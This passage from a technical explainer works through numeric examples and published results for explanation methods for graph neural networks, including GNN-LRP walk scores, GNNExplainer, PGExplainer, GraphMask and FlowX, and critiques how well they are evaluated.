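| Walk | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 3$ | $\gamma$ very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABA | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
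| BBA | −1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 |
| DBA | 4 | 3 | 2.71 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The total stays at 4 for every $\gamma$, but the score of BBA changes sign. Removing B's message to itself would raise the neuron's value from 4 to 5, so the score of −1 matches the effect of removal, unlike the positive scores.

In return, a higher $\gamma$ makes the scores more stable. If a neuron receives inputs of 10 and −9, its value is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, dividing that value between the two inputs gives them scores of 10 and −9. A few layers like this can produce enormous scores that nearly cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores are 1.82 and −0.82.

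The rule also handles negative biases better, because it leaves them out of the denominator. When B subtracts 2 in the running example, the remaining 6 is divided in the ratio 1:2:5, which gives 0.75 to ABA, 1.5 to BBA and 3.75 to DBA. All eight walks then add up to the output of 10. A positive bias is harder to handle, since it can activate a neuron that receives nothing. Schnake and colleagues constrained the biases to be zero or negative when they trained their own synthetic networks.

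When $\gamma$ is above zero, the scores are no longer the terms of the Taylor expansion. Schnake and colleagues justify them with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron separately to first order. This requires the score that reaches a neuron to equal the neuron's value times a factor that is roughly constant for small changes in the layers below. They argue that the factor changes slowly because it depends on those layers through sums over many neurons, but they don't bound the error. Choosing $\gamma$ is also a matter of judgement. They used 2 and 1 for the two layers of a GIN, 3 for the sentences they analysed, and 0.5 or less for VGG-16.

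### Node-flipping tests

To compare GNN-LRP with other methods, Schnake and colleagues added or removed nodes in the order each explanation suggested. In the activation task, they added nodes to an empty graph, trying to raise the network's output as quickly as possible. In the pruning task, they removed nodes from the full graph, trying to change the output as little as possible. After each step, they recorded the output for activation or the size of its change for pruning, then averaged over all the steps. A good explanation therefore has a high activation average and a low pruning average.

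At each step, they used the explanation to predict the output for every possible next set of nodes and chose the best one. With a node-based explanation, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the nodes in the set, while with walks it is the sum of the scores of the walks that stay inside the set. In the running example, suppose we already have A and want to add one more node. D has the highest node score, but adding D leaves A's output at 1, since D can't reach A without B. The walk scores correctly predict outputs of 1 with D, 2 with C and 6 with B.

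The tests covered seven trained networks. Three classified synthetic 20-node graphs by how they had grown, and one classified the sentiment of sentences, using their grammatical structure as the graph. Two were versions of SchNet, a GNN for molecules, and the last was VGG-16.

| Network | Activation: GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | Pruning: GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
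| Synthetic, GCN | 2.72 | 1.86 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.81 | 2.85 | 3.22 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic, spectral network | 2.29 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 2.22 | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 20.05 | 19.95 | 20.23 | 20.12 | 20.72 | 20.37 |
| SchNet, energy (thousands) | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
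| VGG-16 | 14.04 | 12.03 | – | 6.05 | 7.78 | – |

GNN-LRP had the best or joint best result in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was activation on the sentiment task, where GNN-LRP scored 20.05 and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, scored 20.23. Schnake and colleagues used a version of GNNExplainer that chooses the mask to maximise the network's output, which is close to what the activation task measures. A random order scored 15.27, far below both methods. The published results have no margins of error, so differences as small as the one on SchNet's energy prediction mean little.

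GNN-LRP and GNN-GI tie on SchNet because Schnake and colleagues had to set $\gamma$ to 0 for its structure, which makes the two methods the same. On VGG-16, most of the improvement came from LRP. Switching from gradient times input to LRP for scoring nodes raised the activation result from 9.46 to 13.18, and scoring walks instead of nodes added another 0.86.

These tests check the totals for sets of nodes, so they can't show whether each walk has the right score. Two explanations could divide a subgraph's total differently among its walks and still add the nodes in the same order.

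### What the walks showed in trained networks

Walk scores are most useful when a prediction depends on a combination of nodes. Schnake and colleagues compared the sentiment GNN with a simpler model that looks at each word on its own. In a sentence containing "didn't like", the simpler model counted "like" as positive, while the GNN accounted for the negation. In a sarcastic sentence that the GNN wrongly classified as positive, the relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained" and missed the wider context. The walks also revealed that the GNN was biased, treating the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative.

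In scores averaged over 1,000 molecules, double bonds contributed more to SchNet's energy predictions than single bonds, and triple bonds more than double bonds, as a chemist would expect from their strength. SchNet isn't given bond types, so it must have learned the difference from its inputs, which are the types of the atoms and the distances between them.

The VGG-16 example used a photograph of an arm holding a dumbbell. Earlier work had found that networks use the arm as evidence for "dumbbell". The walks showed where this happens. Two blocks of layers processed the arm and the dumbbell separately, and the next block combined them near the wrist. A map of important pixels could highlight both objects but could not show which layers combined them.

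### Adding up walks without listing them

GNN-LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each walk. Schnake and colleagues rewrite the forward pass so that its output stays the same but standard automatic differentiation returns the LRP score. A mask in each layer lets through only the walk's node at that layer. This works for a few walks, but the number of walks multiplies with every layer. One could stop following a walk once its score falls below a threshold, or first score walks between groups of nodes and then examine the highest-scoring ones more closely.

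Often we only need the total for a subgraph, such as a nitro group in a molecule. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, ICML 2022) shows how to compute this total without listing the walks.

It relies on the distributive law, $xy + xz = x(y+z)$. Walks that share their last steps also share the factors for those steps, so we can add up the earlier parts first and multiply once. In the backward direction, the rule for a subgraph $S$ is

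$$r_J^{(t)} = \sum_{K \in S} T_{JK}^{(t)}\, r_K^{(t+1)},$$

where $r_J^{(t)}$ contains the scores that have reached node $J$ after $t$ layers, one for each of its neurons, and the matrix $T_{JK}^{(t)}$ contains the LRP shares that pass from $K$ back to $J$.

To score the subgraph with nodes A, B and D, we first divide the output of 12 at A into 3 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C. C is outside the subgraph, so we drop its 1. We then divide A's 3 into 1 for A and 2 for B, and B's 8 into 1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for D. The totals are 2 for A, 4 for B and 5 for D, which sum to 11. The individual walks AAA, BAA, ABA, BBA and DBA score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 5, which also sum to 11.

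With two layers, this saves little computation. With ten layers, 5,741 walks would stay inside the subgraph and end at A, but the subgraph would have only 70 layer edges, counting self-loops. In general, for a subgraph with $|S|$ nodes and a network with $T$ layers, the amount of computation falls from the order of $|S|^T$ to the order of $T|S|^2$, so it grows linearly with depth.

Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on subgraphs of five nodes. For a GIN on synthetic graphs, listing the walks took 0.22 seconds with three layers and 142 seconds with seven, while the new method took 0.004 and 0.010 seconds. On Reddit discussion threads, which averaged 430 nodes, listing the walks ran out of memory or took longer than six minutes, while the new method took 0.2 seconds.

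A sum over walks inside a subgraph omits any walk that leaves it, even for one step. Xiong and colleagues therefore also define a version that includes walks that are partly outside. It multiplies a walk's score by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each visit to an outside node. In the example, ACA visits C once, so the subgraph's total becomes $11 + \alpha$. They compared the new method with three simpler ones in eight tests on MUTAG and a set of sentences, and it was best in six. However, they picked the best $\alpha$ for each method after seeing the results, so these figures are optimistic.

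Sometimes we want the most important walks instead of a total. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds them by keeping only the best option at each node. In the example, the best first steps are from B to A, which brings 2, from D to B, which brings 5, and from A to C, which brings 1. All the second steps have a weight of 1, so we only have to compare 2, 5 and 1 to see that DBA is the best walk.

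Negative scores complicate the search because two negative factors have a positive product. Xiong and colleagues therefore search for the walks with the largest absolute scores and continue down the list until they have enough positive ones. When embeddings contain many numbers, a walk's score is the sum of the scores of all its routes through individual neurons, so the walk with the best single route may not have the highest score. For example, a walk with routes scoring 5 and −4 totals 1, while a walk with routes scoring 2 and 2 totals 4. Xiong and colleagues' method finds the best routes through neurons exactly, but it approximates the best walks between nodes by averaging over the neurons.

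He, Mishne and colleagues combine the neurons only at the last layer instead of averaging them at each step. They tested both methods on a network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, using only cases with a single shortest path. Their method found the correct path 99.07% of the time, compared with 91.12% for averaging. Both methods took about eight seconds.

### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

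Gui and colleagues, who score walks by removing layer edges, object that GNN-LRP follows the gradient-times-input scheme, which they say fails the parameter-randomisation test. This test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. A method's scores can add up exactly to the output even if the method fails this test.

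Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied it to image classifiers. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output. Plain gradients changed as they should, but a method called guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were random.

Gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute values of the scores stayed in a similar order. But with signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the similarity to the multiplication by the input, which can dominate the gradient, especially when many inputs are zero. The input can also dominate the scores of walks.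 In the example, CAA and CCA would score 0 with any weights because C's feature is 0.

It is therefore too strong to say that gradient times input "fails", at least if we keep the signs. We also can't judge GNN-LRP by gradient times input, because the two are the same only when $\gamma$ is 0 and the network has no biases. With a higher $\gamma$, a different problem can arise.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied the $z^+$ rule, a form of LRP that divides each neuron's score among its positive contributions only. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the score starts at the first neuron, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts at the second neuron, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. If the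 two neurons at the top represent different classes, their explanations are therefore almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices like these almost always behaves this way, so the last layers lose their influence on the explanation. In VGG-16, the $z^+$ rule gave practically identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. The effect was already strong in a network with six layers. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because its negative shares keep the explanations distinct.

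GNN-LRP with a positive $\gamma$ lies between the two. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) states as a known result that the rule approaches the version of LRP that uses only positive contributions as $\gamma$ grows. In the one-step example above, the score of BBA rises from −1 at $\gamma = 0$ to 1 in the limit, and 86% of that rise has occurred by $\gamma = 3$, the value used for the sentences. Negative shares remain at any finite $\gamma$, but they may not be enough to prevent explanations from converging. Sixt and colleagues found that convergence still occurred under a common rule that weights negative contributions half as much as positive ones.

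Keeping the walks separate doesn't remove the risk, because GNN-LRP still multiplies matrices over the neurons within each node. The risk should be smaller in a GNN with two or three layers than in a deep image classifier, but this is an inference. Gui and colleagues cite earlier work for their objection, and Sixt and colleagues tested neither GNNs nor the $\gamma$ rule. A direct test would randomise a GNN's top layer and compare the signed walk scores before and after, for several values of $\gamma$.

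Some researchers also doubt how much the randomisation test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. To pass with such images, an explanation has to depend on what the network was trained to detect. An ordinary photograph with one central object can't show whether it does.

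The closest evidence for GNNs comes from a comparison of LRP rules for scoring nodes. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted known patterns in synthetic graphs and trained GNNs to detect them. For three kinds of structured pattern, the networks made no errors, and the $\gamma$ rule always ranked a correct node first and placed about 93% to 98% of the total score on the correct nodes. The $z^+$ rule spread its scores more widely on the same networks, so the $\gamma$ rule was not simply behaving like the $z^+$ rule. When the signal was very sparse, the networks were only about 80% accurate. Under every version of LRP, the top-ranked node was then correct in only about 30% of cases, and the correct nodes received about a fifth of the total score.

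## What does masking edges and messages show?

Masking methods change the network's computation, whereas walk scores divide an output it has already computed. A mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that weaken or block chosen edges, messages or features. The usual aim is to block as much as possible without losing the prediction, so that the part of the graph that remains is enough to produce it. An edge can contribute a lot and still be unnecessary, so a mask is not a list of contributions, though people often read it as one.

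### GNNExplainer

The best-known masking method takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and returns a small subgraph $G_S$ with a few of its node features, $X_S$. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph that has the most mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

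The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one class and highest if all classes are equally likely. The first term is constant because the model is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes the prediction least uncertain.

To explain why the model chose class $y$, Ying and colleagues minimise $-\log P(y)$, which is low only if $y$ gets a high probability. Minimising entropy alone could select a subgraph that makes the model certain of a different class. With two classes, a subgraph that makes the model 99% sure of the other class has an entropy of 0.06, while one that gives the original class 80% has an entropy of 0.50.

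A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \text{penalties}.$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, and $M$ holds one learned number per edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

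Each weight stands for the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Strictly, we should draw many random subgraphs with these probabilities and average the loss, but GNNExplainer runs the network once with fractional edges. The two methods give different results in the running example, which has edges A–B, A–C and B–D and an output of 12 at A. If each edge is present with probability 1/2, the average output over the eight subgraphs is 5.25. One run with every edge at half weight gives 4.75, because the walks ABA and ACA cross the same edge twice and are halved twice, while in the average they are halved only once.

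Ying and colleagues justify the single run with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the loss is convex. But for a convex loss, the inequality makes the loss from the single run a lower bound on the average loss, not the upper bound they describe, so a low value doesn't guarantee a low average. They also say that the convexity assumption doesn't hold for neural networks, so the remaining support for the single run is that it worked in their experiments.

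GNNExplainer penalises the sum of the edge mask's weights, which favours small explanations. It also penalises the entropy of each weight. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so this pushes the weight towards 0 or 1. After 100 to 300 steps, GNNExplainer discards the edges with low weights and keeps the connected piece that contains the target node.

A second mask, $F$, has one weight per feature and applies to all nodes in the subgraph. Multiplying features by $F$ would miss those whose value is 0. If a paper in Cora doesn't contain the word "protein", multiplying that 0 by any weight changes nothing, even if the model relies on the word's absence. Ying and colleagues instead replace a masked feature with a value $Z$ drawn at random from the data:

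$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

The feature keeps its real value when $F = 1$ and takes the random one when $F = 0$. Sometimes the random value adds the word "protein" to the paper, and if this lowers the probability of the predicted class, training raises the weight for that word.

The main experiment tested whether GNNExplainer could find patterns that Ying and colleagues had planted in graphs. In one dataset, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and added some random edges. The GNN had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside one. The planted patterns in the other datasets included six-node rings and three-by-three grids. The researchers treated the edges of the planted pattern as the correct answer and measured how well each method's scores identified them. GNNExplainer beat the baselines by 17.1% on average and by up to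 43.0% on the grids, but the baselines were weak by later standards. They were the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix and the attention weights of a separately trained GAT.

### How the mask enters the network

In PyTorch Geometric (PyG), the library that Fey and colleagues describe, a function in *utils.py* applies the edge mask by giving every message-passing layer the same list of edge weights. The list has a separate entry for each direction of an edge. In PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, each layer computes its messages as usual, then multiplies each message by its edge's weight before adding them up. Self-loops that a layer adds always keep a weight of 1.

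Di Mauro and colleagues point out that this masks messages after the network has computed their factors. Masking the adjacency matrix, as in the published formula, would also change the factors on other messages in a GCN.

Because every layer uses the same mask weights, the mask can't show which layer used an edge. Let $w$ be the weight of B → A in the running example, with every other edge at 1. The output at A is $2 + 10w$, where $2w$ comes from the message in layer 1 and $8w$ from the message in layer 2. With a separate weight for each layer, the output would be $2 + 2w_1 + 8w_2$. If the prediction required an output of at least 9, the layer 2 message would be enough, since the output is 10 without the layer 1 message. GNNExplainer would still have to keep or weaken both messages together.

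The default settings also keep the weights from getting close to 0 or 1. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* starts the numbers in $M$ at random values around 0, so most edge weights start near 0.5. It then takes 100 steps with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01. Adam scales each number's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a number with a steady gradient moves by about 0.01 per step, whether that gradient is large or small. Over 100 steps it moves by about 1, which takes a weight from 0.5 to roughly 0.27 or 0.73. An edge that matters a lot can therefore end up with nearly the same weight as one that matters a little.

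PyG also handles features differently from the original paper. It multiplies them by the mask, so a masked feature shrinks towards 0 instead of being replaced by a random value. The user can choose one weight per node, one per feature, or one for every feature of every node. With the last option, a feature whose value is 0 has no gradient, and the code treats it as not involved in the prediction. Ying and colleagues introduced random values to handle this case.

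### Many masks for one prediction

Suppose that the GNN in the running example puts A in the positive class whenever A's output is above 1.5. Several masks preserve that prediction:

| Edges kept | Output at A | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12 | Positive |
| A–B only | 6 | Positive |
| A–C only | 2 | Positive |
| B–D only | 1 | Negative |
| None | 1 | Negative |
| All, each at weight 0.27 | 2.59 | Positive |

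The smallest explanations are the single edges A–B and A–C, each of which is enough to preserve the class. Deleting A–B from the full graph lowers the output from 12 to 2, while deleting A–C only lowers it to 11. Neither deletion changes the class. Neither explanation includes B–D, which carries D's 5 towards A.

In the last row, every edge has a low weight, but together the edges still carry enough information to keep the prediction, so low weights don't mean that none of the edges matters. If we discard all edges below 0.5, as people often do to get a clean subgraph, the output falls to 1 and the class changes.

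GNNExplainer uses the probability of the class, so it wouldn't treat A–B and A–C as equally good. Suppose the probability of the positive class is $\sigma(y - 1.5)$, where $y$ is A's output. A–C alone then gives 62.2%, and A–B alone gives 98.9%. Adding B–D to A–B raises the output by 5 but the probability only to 99.99%, which lowers the loss by 0.011. PyG's default size penalty is 0.005 for a full edge weight, and only D → B counts because B → D has no effect on A. Ignoring the entropy penalty, the edge is barely worth keeping, and a size penalty three times as large would remove it.

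A mask also lowers the loss if it makes the model more confident than it was on the full graph. If C sent A a large negative message, blocking that message would raise the probability of the positive class, so the explanation would leave the message out. Someone reading the explanation couldn't tell that C's message had counted against the prediction.

Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice of mask is unstable in practice. When they ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph with different random starting weights, the edge rankings often correlated only weakly. In a separate pilot, they couldn't confirm that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 steps, 16 times the default.

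### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small network to produce edge masks for many predictions. Their method, PGExplainer, scores edges but not features. For a graph-level prediction, the score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j]),$$

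where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two nodes' final embeddings in the GNN. For the prediction of a single node $v$, the MLP also receives $z_v$, since an edge may matter for one node and not for another.

During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. The GNN runs on the weighted graph, and training adjusts the MLP, but not the GNN, to keep the prediction close to the original, again with penalties on size and entropy. After training, explaining a new graph takes one pass of the MLP over its edges.

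The weights can remain partial here too. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 5 to only 2, because very low temperatures can make training harder. At a temperature of 2, an edge with a score of −4 still gets a weight of 0.12 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

Sharing the MLP helps when evidence is duplicated. If a symmetry of a molecule swaps two nitro groups, their atoms have the same embeddings, so PGExplainer gives both groups the same scores. GNNExplainer can drop one group if the other is enough for the prediction. In an example molecule from Luo and colleagues, PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and part of one nitro group.

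Luo and colleagues repeated the test with planted patterns and added two graph-classification tasks. In one, every graph contained either a house or a five-node ring. The other used 4,337 molecules and counted nitro and amino groups as the correct explanation for the mutagenic ones. PGExplainer's AUC for picking out the correct edges was up to 13.0% higher than the best competitor's on node classification and up to 24.7% higher on graph classification. PGExplainer was also up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train the MLP. The GNN was 87% accurate on the molecules, so we can't assume it always relied on the groups that count as correct.

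The shared MLP also receives more information than the GNN had when it sent its messages. A node's final embedding summarises its whole neighbourhood, so the MLP could learn to recognise nodes that belong to a house. It might then highlight every edge of the house, even if the GNN used only some of those edges to identify it.

### GraphMask

In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov address several of these problems with GraphMask. It has a separate gate for every layer edge, and it replaces a blocked message instead of setting it to zero:

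$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(t)} = z_{uv}^{(t)}\, m_{uv}^{(t)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(t)}\big)\, b^{(t)}.$$

The gate $z_{uv}^{(t)}$ controls whether the message $m_{uv}^{(t)}$ from $u$ to $v$ goes through. If it is blocked, the baseline $b^{(t)}$ replaces it, a learned vector shared by all blocked messages in a layer. A message may matter only because it adds to the number of messages, and replacing it preserves that number. In the earlier averaging example, A's neighbour C sent a 0, which mattered only because it made A divide by three instead of two. A baseline of 0 gives the same average, so GraphMask could mark C's message as superfluous.

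A "superfluous" message can therefore still contribute to the output. In the running example, C sends a 1 to A in layer 2. If the baseline in that layer were also 1, replacing the message with the baseline would leave the output at 12, while setting the message to 0 would lower the output to 11.

GraphMask searches for the fewest open gates that keep the output within a chosen distance of the original. It trains the gates using a distribution that can produce exact zeros, because any nonzero weight could let information through. An edge's score is the probability that its gate is nonzero.

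A small network sets each gate from the message and the embeddings of the two nodes at that point in the computation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train this network on many examples and don't give it the final prediction, to avoid what they call hindsight bias. This bias occurs when a search that is given the prediction finds a small set of edges that could have produced it, although the model used many more.

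They tested this on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 edges of several colours, all pointing to the centre. Given two colours, a one-layer GNN had to predict whether the first had more edges than the second, and it was always right. The correct explanation contains every edge of both colours, because the model has to count them all. Suppose four edges are black and two are blue, and the question is whether black has more. Keeping any one black edge and blocking the rest still gives "yes", because 1 is more than 0. There are therefore four equally small masks, and each keeps only one of the six edges that the model counted. If the answer is "no", a mask can block every edge without changing the answer.

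| Method | Share of chosen edges that were correct | Share of correct edges found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, fitted to one graph at a time | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

GNNExplainer almost exactly matched the search for the smallest sufficient set, so it optimized its objective successfully. Training on many graphs solved the problem for GraphMask because a rule without access to the answer can't identify which single edge would be enough.

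Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN that answers questions from several documents. The nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities, and edges link mentions that, for example, have the same text or appear in the same document. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Removing a random quarter of the kept messages lowered accuracy much more, so most of them weren't redundant.

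GraphMask placed 51.6% of the messages it kept in the first layer, while GNNExplainer gave that layer 4.3% of its total score and Integrated Gradients gave it 11.3%. Blocking the whole first layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer, which supports GraphMask's result. One type of edge, which joins mentions that have no other link, accounted for 31.9% of all kept messages in the first layer and none in the other two, a difference that a single weight per edge across all layers could not represent.

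The kept messages connected the question to the chosen answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so they weren't specific to the chosen answer. The model apparently gathers evidence about all the candidates, and the mask can't show which evidence favoured which candidate.

### Masks in recent comparisons

The most direct recent test gives mixed results for GNNExplainer and poor ones for GraphMask. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on two-layer GCNs and GATs. They removed edges in the order each explanation ranked them and checked at every step whether the model's output had fallen further than with a random order. Their "pertinence" score is the share of steps at which the output had fallen further. For features, they replaced values with those of a typical example with a different prediction. A random ranking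 should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties, because ties count as failures.

| Task | GNNExplainer: edges | Features | GraphMask: edges | Features | Gradient × input: edges | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node classification | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Node regression | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Edge classification | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
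| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

GNNExplainer found important features in classification tasks, but its edge rankings were hardly better than random. Gradient times input did better on every measure in the table and took about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.87 to 2.74 for GNNExplainer.

Nerini and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer and GraphMask do worse because they can't access the model's internals and rely on random perturbations. This can't be right for GNNExplainer, which computes gradients through the network at every step. A more likely reason is that the test favors edges whose removal changes the output, while GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough on their own to produce the prediction. If Nerini and colleagues used PyG's default settings, all the weights would also have moved at similar speeds, which could have made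 the ranking less clear.

Nerini and colleagues gave GNNExplainer's edge scores a stability of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 across repeated runs, while Di Mauro and colleagues found weakly correlated rankings. Both findings can be true because the stability score compares the edges' weights, not their order. If one run gives two edges weights of 0.48 and 0.52, and the next gives them 0.52 and 0.48, the ranking reverses but the stability score is 0.96. Weights that all stay near 0.5 will therefore score as stable whatever their order.

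Nerini and colleagues advise against using GraphMask, but their software builds on PyTorch Geometric (PyG), whose version of GraphMask differs from the published method in ways that could explain the low scores. PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer* trains the gates on the one prediction that the user wants to explain, which brings back hindsight bias. It then averages each edge's gates over the layers, so the result no longer shows which layer used the edge. It also normalises every message and applies ReLU before the gate, so the GNN computes something different from the original even when all the gates are open. In the running example, where each message is a single number, the normalisation would turn every message into 0.

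This comparison only included methods that score both edges and features, so it left out PGExplainer. In other tests, PGExplainer hasn't consistently kept its early lead over GNNExplainer. In the tests on DiLink by Sun, Li and Dong, GNNExplainer's AUC was about 0.01 higher in all four comparisons. Chen and colleagues reported 20 fidelity scores for PGExplainer on GIN and GCN models. Higher scores are better, and these ranged from −4.4% to 25.0%, with three below zero. On the usual Fidelity+ measure, a negative score means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the edges identified as its explanation were removed.

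## Can whole message flows be scored by removing them?

GNN-LRP scores walks by dividing the output among them. FlowX, a method from Gui and colleagues, instead scores walks, which they call message flows, by removing them. It treats the walks as players in a Shapley game, so a walk's score should be the average change in the output when that walk joins a random group of other walks.

We usually can't remove one walk by itself, because we can only block layer edges, and blocking a layer edge cuts every walk through it. Suppose the network in the running example, with edges A–B, A–C and B–D, has a third layer. The walk DBAA carries D's input to B, then to A, where it stays. Blocking D → B in layer 1 also cuts DBBA. Blocking B → A in layer 2 also cuts ABAA and BBAA, and blocking A → A in layer 3 cuts seven other walks.

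A two-layer network that makes a prediction for a single node is an exception, because each layer 1 edge belongs to only one walk to that node. Blocking D → B in layer 1 therefore removes only the walk DBA. FlowX uses the same procedure for every network, but the two-layer case is a useful check because we already know each walk's contribution.

### Removing layer edges in random order

FlowX puts all the layer edges in a random order and removes them one at a time until none are left. After each removal, it records how much the output has changed and divides that change equally among the walks the removal cut. It repeats this with a new random order each time and averages each walk's scores over 50 rounds.

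Here are the first two removals in the two-layer example for two possible orders:

| Order | Layer edge removed | Output | Walks cut | Score for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First order | B → A, layer 2 | 12 to 4 | ABA, BBA, DBA | 2.67 |
| | B → A, layer 1 | 4 to 2 | BAA | 2 |
| Second order | D → B, layer 1 | 12 to 7 | DBA | 5 |
| | B → A, layer 2 | 7 to 4 | ABA, BBA | 1.5 |

DBA gets its true value of 5 in the second order, but in the first it shares a drop of 8 with two smaller walks. Averaging over every possible order gives these scores:

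| Walk | Value | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 1 | 1 |
| BAA | 2 | 1.625 |
| CAA | 0 | 0.375 |
| ABA | 1 | 1.625 |
| BBA | 2 | 2.25 |
| DBA | 5 | 4.125 |
| ACA | 1 | 0.833 |
| CCA | 0 | 0.167 |

The scores add up to 12 because the changes in each round add up to the whole drop from 12 to 0. But the equal split pulls each score towards the average of the walks that share its layer 2 edge, so CAA and CCA get positive scores even though they carry nothing. A true Shapley value is zero for a player that never changes the outcome, so these scores only approximate Shapley values. Extra rounds wouldn't help, because the method converges to these scores.

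The equal split assumes that walks cut together contributed equally. This does little harm if a walk is often the only one cut. But if very many walks share a layer 2 edge, each walk's score is about halfway between its own value and the group's average. This pull toward the average is probably stronger in deeper networks, where walks share more layer edges and a removal seldom cuts just one walk.

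### Keeping only one walk

We can always isolate a single walk, even though we often can't remove one without removing others. A walk uses one layer edge per layer, so blocking all other layer edges leaves exactly that walk. In the example, keeping only D → B in layer 1 and B → A in layer 2 gives an output of 5, which is the value of DBA. In a linear network without biases, one run per walk therefore gives every walk's exact value, with no need for random orders.

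This doesn't hold for nonlinear functions. Suppose again that B subtracts 2 from its sum in layer 1 and then applies ReLU. With every layer edge in place, B sends 1 + 2 + 5 − 2 = 6 to A. If we isolate the three walks through B, DBA delivers 3, and ABA and BBA deliver nothing, because 1 − 2 and 2 − 2 aren't positive. The isolated values add up to 3 instead of 6 because the bias is now applied to each walk separately rather than once to the sum.

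Removing DBA from the full network lowers B's value from 6 to 1, so DBA is worth 5 when the other two walks are present, compared with 3 alone. The Shapley value averages over such situations and gives 4.17 to DBA, 1.17 to BBA and 0.67 to ABA, which add up to 6. This is a good reason to want a Shapley value for walks, even though FlowX's equal split only approximates it.

Isolating several walks at once can also let in walks that we didn't choose. If we keep only the layer edges of DBAA and ABBA in the three-layer network, messages can also follow DBBA and ABAA, because the first step of each walk connects to the later steps of the other. We therefore can't test an explanation made up of only DBAA and ABBA.

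### Training for necessity or sufficiency

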